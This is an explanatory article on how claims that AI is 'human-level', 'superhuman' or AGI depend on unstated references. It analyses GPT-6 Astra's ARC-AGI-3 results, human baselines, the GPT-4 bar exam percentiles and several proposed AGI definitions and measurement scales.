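# Comparing AI capability with human competence: reference levels and what claims about "level" mean

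## What it means to say that an AI has reached a level

People often call an artificial intelligence (AI) system "human-level", "PhD-level" or "superhuman", or say that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label for AI with broad human-like ability that different authors define differently. These statements are level claims. A level claim places an AI's performance at, above or below some standard of human performance, called the reference. Speakers rarely name the reference, and much of the public argument about AI progress is between people who have different references in mind.

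One such argument began on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Four days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Brockman's evidence included a near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that built the benchmark and ran the test, called the same result a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

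### What Astra did on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark of the same name, which consists of 135 short puzzle games. A player looks at a grid of coloured cells, picks one of a few possible moves and sees what changes. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player has to work out each game on the spot. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%.

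ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* scores an AI on each level by dividing the number of moves in a human baseline by the number the AI takes, then squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more than early ones. An AI can think for any length of time between moves without affecting its score.

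ARC Prize tested Astra on 55 games that it keeps hidden from the public, using two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and controls what it can remember. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra's best score with this harness was 62.7%. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for keeping the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and for condensing long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the standard harness.

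There is a reasonable case for each harness. ARC Prize originally kept harness-assisted scores off its official leaderboard because it held that a real AGI should not need outside help built for the task. In its tests, a custom harness had raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game afresh each time. With two memory settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

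OpenAI has the better argument here, since the settings contain no tricks for ARC-AGI-3 and human testers could also remember their reasoning between moves. Still, the 99.9% is the score of a model together with its memory system, and a fair comparison of two models has to use the same harness for both. Many outlets compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that TNW itself had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous jump from Sol's score.

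### Who the "human baseline" is

Another adapter run, at maximum reasoning effort, scored 98.6% and provided the most direct comparison with people. In that run, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, described this in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

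To set the human baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public to spend 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, without having seen it before. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it, and ARC Prize dropped or reworked the rest. The baseline for each level was the median number of moves among the people who completed it. Until April 2026, ARC Prize had used the second-best player's number of moves instead. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize switched to the median because luck on a single early move could determine the old baseline.

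The baseline leaves out people who got stuck, and many did. ARC Prize's published records for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of twelve solved sp80. The "median" player on the last level of sp80 is therefore the slower of two people, and anyone who matches that player has done better than ten of the twelve who tried. Anyone who matches the baseline on r11l has done better than four of ten, though ARC Prize uses the term "human baseline" for both.

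The foundation's slogan that humans can solve 100% of the games is true in that at least two people solved each game, but it does not mean that a typical person scores 100%. momom2, a forum commenter who had read the whole paper, objected that it has no analysis of how many people fail or what the average person scores. OpenAI later used the official gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a low number, but 48% is consistent with the 42% completion rate. The previous benchmark in the series had the same problem. Its leaderboard lists humans at 100%, while the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* argues that the benchmark's own technical paper implies about 53%.

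The hidden games are harder than the public ones, so the average tester would presumably score below 48% on the games that Astra played. The 62.7% score that critics used to play down OpenAI's announcement is therefore probably well above what the average tester would get. However, the testers earned $5 for each game they solved within a fixed session, which gave them a reason to abandon hard games early. People who had to finish might do better.

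The 99.9% supports the claim that Astra with its memory system plays unfamiliar games of this kind about as efficiently as the typical successful beginner, or more so. The 62.7% supports the claim that Astra with only its own notes falls short of the typical successful beginner but probably beats the average one. The 96% implies that Astra outplays the successful beginner on most levels, though not all. These figures don't measure performance at office work, childcare or running a company. ARC Prize points out that the games are closed-ended and deterministic, unlike the real world.

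### The parts of a level claim

Those claims all needed qualifications, and the qualifications follow a pattern. Written out in full, a level claim looks like this:

> System S, on tasks T, under conditions C and at cost K, does at least as well as statistic Q of population P, with reliability R.

The **system**, S, is everything that produced the result, including the software around the model (the harness). TNW credited the harness with Astra's score in its headline. OpenAI can answer that its customers get the same memory features. The two can disagree about this without disputing anything that happened in the run.

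T is the set of tasks used in the comparison. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 tests "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which is only a part of human intelligence. The choice of tasks matters a great deal for Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model moved well ahead on puzzle games but ranked lower than its predecessor on a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Readers could form opposite impressions of Astra from the same results, depending on whether they care about learning new games or about paperwork.

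The conditions, C, cover time, tools, instructions, memory and prior practice. The human testers had up to 30 minutes per game and no notepad. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and it built a maze solver and a program to predict guards' movements. ARC Prize warned against comparing that result with the human tests because the testers had no such tools.

**Cost.** K is what the result costs to produce. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while a human tester cost $12.78 per attempted game, plus the bonus for a solution. The difference hardly matters when asking whether an AI can do this at all, but an employer choosing between the two would consider it first. The human figure is also debatable, since ARC Prize also priced the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain, at less than a tenth of a cent per game.

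The population P is the group of people from whom the reference comes, and the statistic Q is the point within that group, such as the average, the median or the best. ARC Prize uses the median of the people who completed a given level, while OpenAI's 48% is an average over everyone who tried. "Humans score 100%" and "humans score 48%" can therefore both fairly describe the same test sessions.

**Reliability** (R) is how often the system performs at the stated level. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) discusses a chess program that can beat a world champion but also lose to an amateur. One person will call it superhuman because of its best games, while another will distrust it because of its worst. Reliability is a small concern for Astra, because all six adapter runs, at different effort settings, scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. It would matter much more for a system that files tax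 returns.

Few public claims fill in all seven parts. Below, the ARC-AGI-3 result stands beside the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

| Part | Astra with the adapter on ARC-AGI-3 | AGI in OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-6 Astra plus OpenAI's memory features | "autonomous systems" |
| Tasks | 55 hidden puzzle games | "most economically valuable work" |
| Conditions | First sight of each game, no instructions, unlimited thinking between moves | unstated |
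| Cost | $18,817 for the set | unstated |
| Statistic | Median number of moves | unstated |
| Population | Paid members of the public who completed the level | "humans" |
| Reliability | One published score per effort setting | unstated |

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, noticed the same gaps. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked in Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She then asked about environments, conditions and tools. She also pointed out that what counts as "economically valuable", the charter's term, depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

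### Percentile, parity and dominance

One way to describe an AI's level is by percentile, the share of the reference population that its performance beats. Matching the baseline on the last level of the game sp80 puts a player at the 83rd percentile of those who tried the game, while matching it on r11l puts a player only at the 40th. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a well-known scale of AI ability, defines most of its levels by percentiles of skilled adults. A percentile doesn't show the size of the gap, so an AI that barely beats the best player gets the same percentile as one that needs half as many moves as that player.

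Parity means performance equal to the reference on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. Kamradt's phrase was "human parity on the benchmark", but other people tend to leave out "on the benchmark" when they repeat it.

Dominance is a much stronger claim, because it requires the AI to perform at least as well as the reference on every task. Beating the baseline on 96% of levels does not establish it. Neither does a score of 100%, which Astra's successor GPT-6.2 reached in November 2026 according to ARC Prize's *Results*. An AI can score up to 115% on a level, and the surplus can make up for a weak level elsewhere. The formula therefore does not guarantee that an AI scoring 100% matched or beat the median player's efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize says that is what the score means. For example, in a game of five levels weighted 1 to 5, an AI that needs twice the baseline's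 moves on level 1 scores 25% there. If it scores 115% on the other four, its weighted average is 109%, which the rules cap at 100%.

Much of the September dispute is about dominance. Walsh said "I'd be amazed if it really has matched all human cognitive capabilities", and offered to eat his hat if nobody could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. This is a strong argument against dominance, because a single counterexample is enough to refute it. It doesn't count against the weaker claim that Astra is now better than most people at most things they do on a computer, which seems closer to what Brockman meant.

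The same asymmetry explains why ARC Prize was consistent in declining to call a model AGI after it passed the test. Earlier, when the foundation published its human data and AI systems were still far behind, it had written, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Failing at simple games rules out AGI, but passing shows this ability only for those games. The foundation had also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. However, *ARC-AGI-3* invites misunderstanding by describing the official leaderboard as a way to help the public sense how close models are to "human-level general intelligence". A reader who takes that at face value and sees 99.9% will naturally conclude that models are nearly there.

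### Comparing with people and comparing with a fixed standard

Specialists in educational testing distinguish norm-referenced scales, which compare a result with other people's results, from criterion-referenced scales, which compare it with a fixed standard. Placing a pupil in the top tenth of the class is norm-referenced. A driving test is criterion-referenced, because a learner passes or fails regardless of how other learners did. "Human-level" is inherently norm-referenced. ARC-AGI-3 mixes the two, because finishing a level is a fixed standard but the number of moves is scored against the median player.

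Norm-referenced scores can change even when the AI does not. When ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median player as its reference and raised the cap on each level, scores rose by about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. That change was trivial, but choosing different people for the comparison could produce a very large one. Criterion-referenced claims avoid this problem, and for some purposes they are clearly more useful. For example, OpenAI reports that experts who assessed Astra without its production safeguards found it could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choosing inside hardened web browsers. A company that defends a browser does not need to know which percentile of human hackers this corresponds to. But somebody has to choose the standard and justify it, and nobody has produced one that others accept for something as broad as general intelligence.

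Burden draws a related distinction between reporting performance on a test and estimating the underlying capability. Suppose that an AI solves 80% of a set of mazes. That percentage will rise if the tester adds easy mazes, but the size of the largest maze that the AI can reliably solve should not change. That size is also a much better predictor of whether the AI will solve the next maze. ARC-AGI-3 scores measure performance. They do not measure how complicated a game would have to be before Astra failed, and at 99.9% the benchmark has no harder games left to test this.

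### Hidden parameters, and the case for shorthand

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) turns Johnson's kind of question into a general argument that seemingly descriptive definitions of AGI contain hidden parameters, which largely determine whether a system qualifies. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. More evidence about what AI can do will not by itself settle whether a system is AGI, because the rival definitions measure different things. One school measures task performance, another compares a system's profile of mental abilities with that of a well-educated adult, and a third, which began with François Chollet, the inventor of ARC-AGI, measures how efficiently a system learns new skills.

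Aguilera Briones used six families of definition to assess the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was justified only under the performance-based definitions. It was not justified under the skill-acquisition or mental-profile definitions, or under those that sort systems by kinds of capability. Under the economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was actually replacing labour, and the sixth family does not allow yes-or-no answers. The paper acknowledges that the exercise is limited because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and because the evidence comes from 2024 and 2025.

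The case against the claim on skill acquisition relied on the earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, where the best 2025 competition entry scored 24% on the hidden test. Astra scores 95% on ARC-AGI-2. Evidence has therefore changed at least one school's position considerably, which suggests that the disagreement is more responsive to facts than Aguilera Briones implies. The disagreement continues, however, because ARC Prize now accepts that Astra clears its third benchmark but objects that the tasks are too narrow. It plans a fourth for early 2027 that will test invention, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

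Aguilera Briones also asks who writes a definition and who gains from the verdict. A definition written by an interested party can still be correct, but it makes a poor public standard until someone independent can check and revise it. This is a fair concern about OpenAI and Nvidia, and a milder one about ARC Prize, which asks for donations to build the next test.

A natural reply is that people need a rough word. Employers put "fluent in French" in job advertisements even though nobody has an exact threshold for it. "AGI" was once useful in the same way. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term served as a banner in the 1990s for researchers who wanted to build thinking machines when most of their field had given up on the idea. They could pursue that goal without agreeing on what would count as reaching it. A voter who hears that AI now matches educated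 adults at a lot of desk work has learned something true and important, even if most of the seven parts are left unspecified. If every speaker had to specify them, only specialists would talk about AI's level. Aguilera Briones grants part of this, calling the term "indispensable to current discourse".

The reply holds for much ordinary conversation, but it depends on listeners filling the blanks in roughly the same way, and with AGI they do not. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues AGI arrived with the first large language models, because generality and level of ability are separate and those models were already general. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, holds that a system that has to read the whole internet to learn does not qualify even now. Their answers differ by years, and Astra's scores would not resolve the disagreement. "Fluent in French" would be just as useless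 if half of all employers took it to mean being able to order a coffee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's own chief executive, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term".

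## The typical person as the reference

People who hear "human-level" probably picture an ordinary person, not a surgeon or a chess champion. The typical-person reference compares an AI with that ordinary person, usually the median member of some group, who does better than half the group and worse than the other half. Who counts as the median member depends heavily on who is in the group.

The widest reference group is everyone alive. It includes babies, people with dementia and many adults who never finished school, so its median score on almost any written test is low. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer adults with at least a secondary education, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a higher bar, the "well-educated adult". For exams, the people who sat them can serve as the reference group, but they have usually studied for the exam. A lot of AI research uses whoever is easy to recruit,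 such as graduate students or crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online).

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises these convenience samples, but good alternatives are scarce. One of the paper's own sources, the ICAR reasoning tests, has results from nearly 97,000 people in 199 countries, but about three quarters lived in the United States, most were students, and their average age was 26.

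### GPT-4 and the bar exam

American lawyers have to pass a bar exam to get a licence. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed at around the 90th percentile. Researchers Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito put its score at 297, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Arizona, which has a high pass mark, requires 273.

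Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, examined which test-takers GPT-4 had outscored. Its reported 90th-percentile ranking came from February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many February candidates failed the previous July and score well below the usual candidates. Martínez then compared the same reported score with those of other groups.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
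|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | not given |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 48th | 15th |

The original researchers reject this conclusion, VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports. But the 90th percentile is hard to defend as a headline figure, because no reader would assume the comparison group was full of people who had already failed the exam. Which of the lower figures to use depends on the claim. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez says the most accurate comparison is with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the claim is about GPT-4 as a lawyer. GPT-4's pass doesn't depend on the comparison group, because its score of 297 is above the 273 needed to pass.

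Nearly everyone in the four groups had been to law school, so none of the groups is typical in the ordinary sense. Most adults would fail a bar exam badly. Compared with them, GPT-4 was far above human level in law in 2023, even though about 85% of the candidates who passed had written better essays than it did.

### Why use an ordinary person at all

The October 2025 forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues against requiring an AGI to be able to do anything that any human can do. Such a system would have to match Einstein at physics and the best person in every other field, which no human has ever done. People nevertheless call this standard "human-level" and treat AI's failure to meet it as proof that AGI is far off.

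The comparison is also practical. Readers know from daily life roughly what an ordinary person can do, so it is informative without a technical appendix. Ben Goertzel, an early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". He is right that machines have no particular reason to stop improving there, but this is a less convincing reason to drop the comparison, because people don't have the same intuitive sense of what a score on a researcher's scale means.

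Because nobody masters everything, an AI shouldn't be required to match every human at their best, but its gaps may still matter. Most things a given person can't do take years of training or unusual talent, and they vary from person to person. Almost everyone can still follow a film or learn the routines of a new job. An AI might win medals in mathematics but lack some of these common abilities, a combination that is rare in people. Two prominent attempts to apply the typical-person reference disagree about how much such a gap matters.

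### Legg's minimal AGI

Shane Legg, who helped coin the term AGI, uses the stricter version. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he defined minimal AGI, the milestone in his forecasts, as an AI that can do at least the "cognitive things people can typically do". An AI that met only a lower bar would still fail at things anyone would expect of a person, while a lot of people would fall short of a much higher one. Legg reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human thought, including new theories in physics and great symphonies.

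Legg's proposed test has two phases. The AI first attempts a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which the testers already know typical human performance. If it fails any of them, it fails the test. If it passes them all, a team of people spends a month or more looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't, and the team may look inside the system to find one. If they find none, Legg would for most practical purposes call the AI minimal AGI. Toby Walsh's offer to eat his hat over GPT-6 Astra was in effect a bet on the second phase.

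Legg's definition of minimal AGI requires an AI to at least match the typical person on every task in a collection, so "minimal" understates the requirement. Taken literally, the definition is also open to Legg's own objection to higher standards, because if the pass mark on each task is the median human score, an ordinary person fails about half the tasks and probably no human passes all of them. The definition makes more sense if the collection contains only tasks that nearly everyone can do, with a pass mark that nearly everyone reaches. Legg seems to mean this, because elsewhere in the interview he describes minimal AGI as the point where an AI stops failing in ways that would be surprising in a person.

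In December 2025 Legg thought AI had not yet reached the level of a typical person, because models were poor at learning on the job over a long period and had trouble reasoning about pictures. They struggled, for example, to work out that a blue car looks smaller than a red one only because it is further away. The second criticism is already at least partly out of date, because Astra can now figure out unfamiliar visual games in fewer moves than the median person who finishes them. Those games last only minutes, however, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can learn a job over several months.

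In *No Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had attacked an earlier wording of the definition in 2023, comparing it to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. He argued that people are bad at long multiplication, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human, because a calculator has to be right every time. This is a good argument about which tools are worth buying, but a weak objection to Legg's definition, which sets a minimum and allows an AI to multiply perfectly.

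Marcus has a stronger argument about reliability, which his definition of AGI requires at a human level or beyond. Ordinary people rarely fail at basic tasks they know how to do. A system could therefore pass a test that gives each task once, yet do worse than a typical person over a working week. Some of Marcus's examples are out of date, though. He wrote that language models could not stick to the explicit rules of a game like chess, but models now work out the rules of new games without instructions.

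### The *Nature* comment and its critics

The looser approach comes from four academics. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the large language models (LLMs) of the time already had general intelligence. They started from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then removed several requirements that individual people don't meet either, such as perfection and mastery of every subject. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen states the conclusion in a University of California summary by Erika Johnson: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

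Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson mentions an experiment in which judges judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be. The second tier is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that people routinely credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

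They are right about that last point, but the tiers can't show whether a model has the shared core. Winning an olympiad medal is far beyond the typical person, but it doesn't make up for failing at something basic that the typical person can do. Two months earlier, Legg had used much the same ordinary person as a reference and said that AI had not yet reached that level. He and Chen and colleagues mostly agreed about what models could do, but Chen and colleagues require only enough breadth and depth, while Legg considers a single surprising gap disqualifying.

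The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out a related problem in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do. When critics object that language models have no bodies, they call the objection anthropocentric and point to Stephen Hawking, whose disability did not diminish his intelligence. Story replied that the definition was already anthropocentric. A disembodied alien might well be intelligent, but it would not fit the definition because it would lack some human abilities. Story seems right. Chen and colleagues could leave movement out of the task set, but their claim would then cover fewer tasks than "almost all".

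Other critics focus on the mechanism behind the performance more than on which humans or tasks to use. In *AI and the human mind* (2026), also in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci argues that people built language models and know that they work as statistical optimisers of word prediction, which explains their behaviour without any need to invoke intelligence. By the same reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, but they would still be intelligent.

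Tim Maudlin's version, also at Daily Nous, is better. He argues that a huge look-up table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent. He adds that a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not after learning that someone has been making convincing fakes.

A level claim about a stated set of tasks survives this objection, because a look-up table that passes the bar exam has still passed it. Problems arise when people generalise from those tasks to others. Someone who passes the bar can almost certainly also take a phone message and remember a client from last week, because these abilities usually occur together in people, but they may not occur together in an AI.

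*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a study of how people and models rate the reliability of news sources. Models often reached the same verdicts as people, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment while models gave confident answers. This counts against parity with ordinary people, who know when to hold back. The paper also plays down AI's proofs of open mathematical problems because they recombine known techniques. That may be a fair objection to claims of genius-level ability, but it doesn't apply when the reference is a typical person, who could not have produced the proofs by any technique.

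A more radical objection is that no individual makes a good reference. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social and collective, so an AI that outdoes isolated individuals has not surpassed it. This is a strong reason not to read "better than a person" as "better than people collectively", but an AI can still be better than a person.

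### A percentile for each of ten faculties

A more careful way to measure an AI against ordinary people would be to test both on the same broad set of abilities. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, set out a protocol for this. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks:

- perception
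- generation, which means producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Problem solving and social cognition are the last two of the ten, and both draw on several of the others. Generation includes controlling a body or a robot, so Chen and colleagues' disembodied models would score lower on it.

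In the first step of the protocol, the AI takes a wide range of tests for each faculty. The questions should be private, so that a model can't have seen them in training, and an outside party should check the results. Next, a large sample of people takes the same tests with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States), because real-world tasks require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only as adults and sharpen through schooling. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the AI beats on each faculty. This produces a capability profile of ten percentiles, which don't have to be merged into one score.

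The protocol is a clear improvement on most human baselines because it specifies the population and shows weaknesses that an average would hide. However, Burnell and colleagues do not say which country or countries the sample should represent, which could make a large difference. The protocol is also still a proposal, and the profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are missing for much of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, which are some of the areas where critics suspect the gaps are.

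One of the imaginary systems scores above the median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe it as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, which is true for each faculty separately but not for all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on every one. Human abilities tend to go together, but even with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the share is only one in eleven. By symmetry, an AI exactly at the median on every faculty would beat about one person in eleven on all ten, and about one in eleven would beat it on all ten. Few people are typical at everything, so such an AI would be more of an all-rounder than most people.

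### A scale for the whole world's population

Romero and colleagues chose the widest group, everyone alive. They use it to fix the units of a scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. The difficulty level L of a task is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would succeed at it and B is a base. Each step up the scale makes success B times rarer. With B = 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. A task that half of all people can do is at only 0.3, so nearly the whole scale lies above the typical person.

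In one question from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed using a formula that links his steps per minute to the length of his pace. Only 19% got it right. If the same share of all people could do it, the question's level would be −log₁₀(0.19), or about 0.72. If only 5% could, the level would be 1.3.

Nobody has given that question to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate the result. The prompt describes the question, the people who took the test and their success rate. The model then estimates how a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world would do, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and illness.

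To check whether models can make this kind of adjustment, the researchers gave five models the success rate of one subgroup, such as a single country's pupils, and had them predict the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the models' average errors ranged from 3 to 4 percentage points, about half the 6.8-point error that came from assuming everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, their errors ranged from 12 to 16 points. Making no adjustment gave an error of 12.9 points, a smaller error than three of the five models made.

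The TIMSS failures also had a pattern. In a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, the models' predictions correlated at about 0.59 with the real results. In another group, which included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02. Romero and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to cultural distance and expect better models to improve on it. They may be right, but most people live outside the English-speaking countries, so for now the method fails where it matters most for a world scale. Even a perfect result would only show that a model can extrapolate from part of a sample to the whole sample. We have no correct answers for checking an extrapolation from schoolchildren and volunteers to all of humanity. At present, these estimates are reasonable for small adjustments between similar groups, but little better than guesses for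 the world population.

Choosing the base is also difficult. Romero and colleagues began with B = 10 for every ability. They compared a language model's grades of each question's demands, on a scale from 0 to 5, with the estimated world success rates and found that each ability needed a different base.

| Ability | Fitted base B | Share who succeed at level 3, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
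| Attention and scanning | 17 | 1 in 5,100 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2 |

"Level 3" therefore means something very different from one ability to the next, so comparing an AI's raw levels across abilities is misleading. But the fitted bases aren't ready to use either. Each is calculated from the slope of a line and ignores the height at which the line starts. For spatial reasoning, the line starts so high that it predicts fewer than 2% of people would succeed at level 3, while the base implies half would. For social cognition, there were so few hard questions that the line slopes the wrong way, implying that harder questions are easier.

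Romero and colleagues warn that because "everyone" includes babies and people in cognitive decline, this "human level" may be easier for an AI to reach than the level of healthy, educated adults. They mean the world population to be a unit of measurement, not a target, though headline writers may confuse the two. Any narrower group can also be placed on the scale.

### Tasks that most people can't do

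Most people cannot remove an appendix, so the median person's success rate is zero. A robot that succeeded in one operation out of fifty would be above the median human but too unreliable for any hospital to use. Percentiles also do little to distinguish good surgeons from bad ones. If one person in 10,000 can do the operation, every surgeon from the worst to the best is in the top 0.01%. On Romero and colleagues' scale with B = 10, the operation is at level 4, which shows that the skill is rare but not how well anyone performs it.

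The same thing happens with any skill that few people have. The median person speaks no Finnish, so a model that knows a few phrases would exceed them. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The typical person would presumably score zero, so a model that scored 5% would be just as clearly "above human level". One reply to the October 2025 forum post says that everything interesting humanity does "is done by thing[s] that most humans can't do". That describes most of the work that AI companies hope to sell, but it is too sweeping, since raising children is interesting and most people can do it.

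The typical person is a much more useful reference for tasks that nearly everyone can do. An AI system's failure on such a task is informative because it is unexpected. If an assistant forgets on Thursday what its manager told it on Monday, winning a mathematics medal does not make up for that problem.

Other replies to the post suggest extending the reference to skilled tasks by comparing the AI with a median person who has had some training. One commenter proposes a month. Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, the commenter points out, but it seems fair to expect an AGI to play about as well as a casual player. A month is plausible for chess or a spreadsheet program but far too short for surgery, so the original poster suggests "appropriate training" instead. For a surgeon, that means medical school and years of supervised practice. Nobody knows how the median person would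 do after that training, because medical schools don't admit the median person and some of those they admit drop out. The AI can therefore be compared only with people who finished the training and became surgeons.

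## Skilled workers and the best humans as the reference

A hospital that compares a surgical robot with surgeons has to decide which surgeons to use as the reference. It could use the median practitioner, who is better than half the people who do the work for a living. It could use a top expert, such as the best surgeon in a hundred. Or it could use the best performance any human has achieved on each operation. The records for fifty operations might belong to fifty different surgeons, each on an unusually good day.

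People use "expert-level" and "superhuman" loosely for all three. In *Superhuman?*, a GPT-4-era essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick calls an AI superhuman if it is better than most humans, "or even most experts". One of his examples is a trial in which 149 actors playing patients exchanged text messages with either one of 20 primary care doctors or a medical language model from Google. Doctors who rated the conversations scored the model higher on 28 of 32 characteristics and equal on the other four. The trial is good evidence about ordinary primary care doctors working by text message, but weak evidence about the best diagnosticians, because the 20 doctors probably didn't include any.

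Mollick is more careful later in the essay and proposes separate tiers. He uses "Artificial Focused Intelligence" for an AI that beats the average expert at one clearly defined and important task, though the best people still do better. He uses "Weak AGI" for an AI that beats the average expert at every task in at least some jobs.

### The DeepMind ladder

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) set out the "Levels of AGI" scale, in which each reference has its own level. They rate narrow systems, built for one task or a few, separately from general ones.

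| Level | Required performance | Narrow systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
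| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) |

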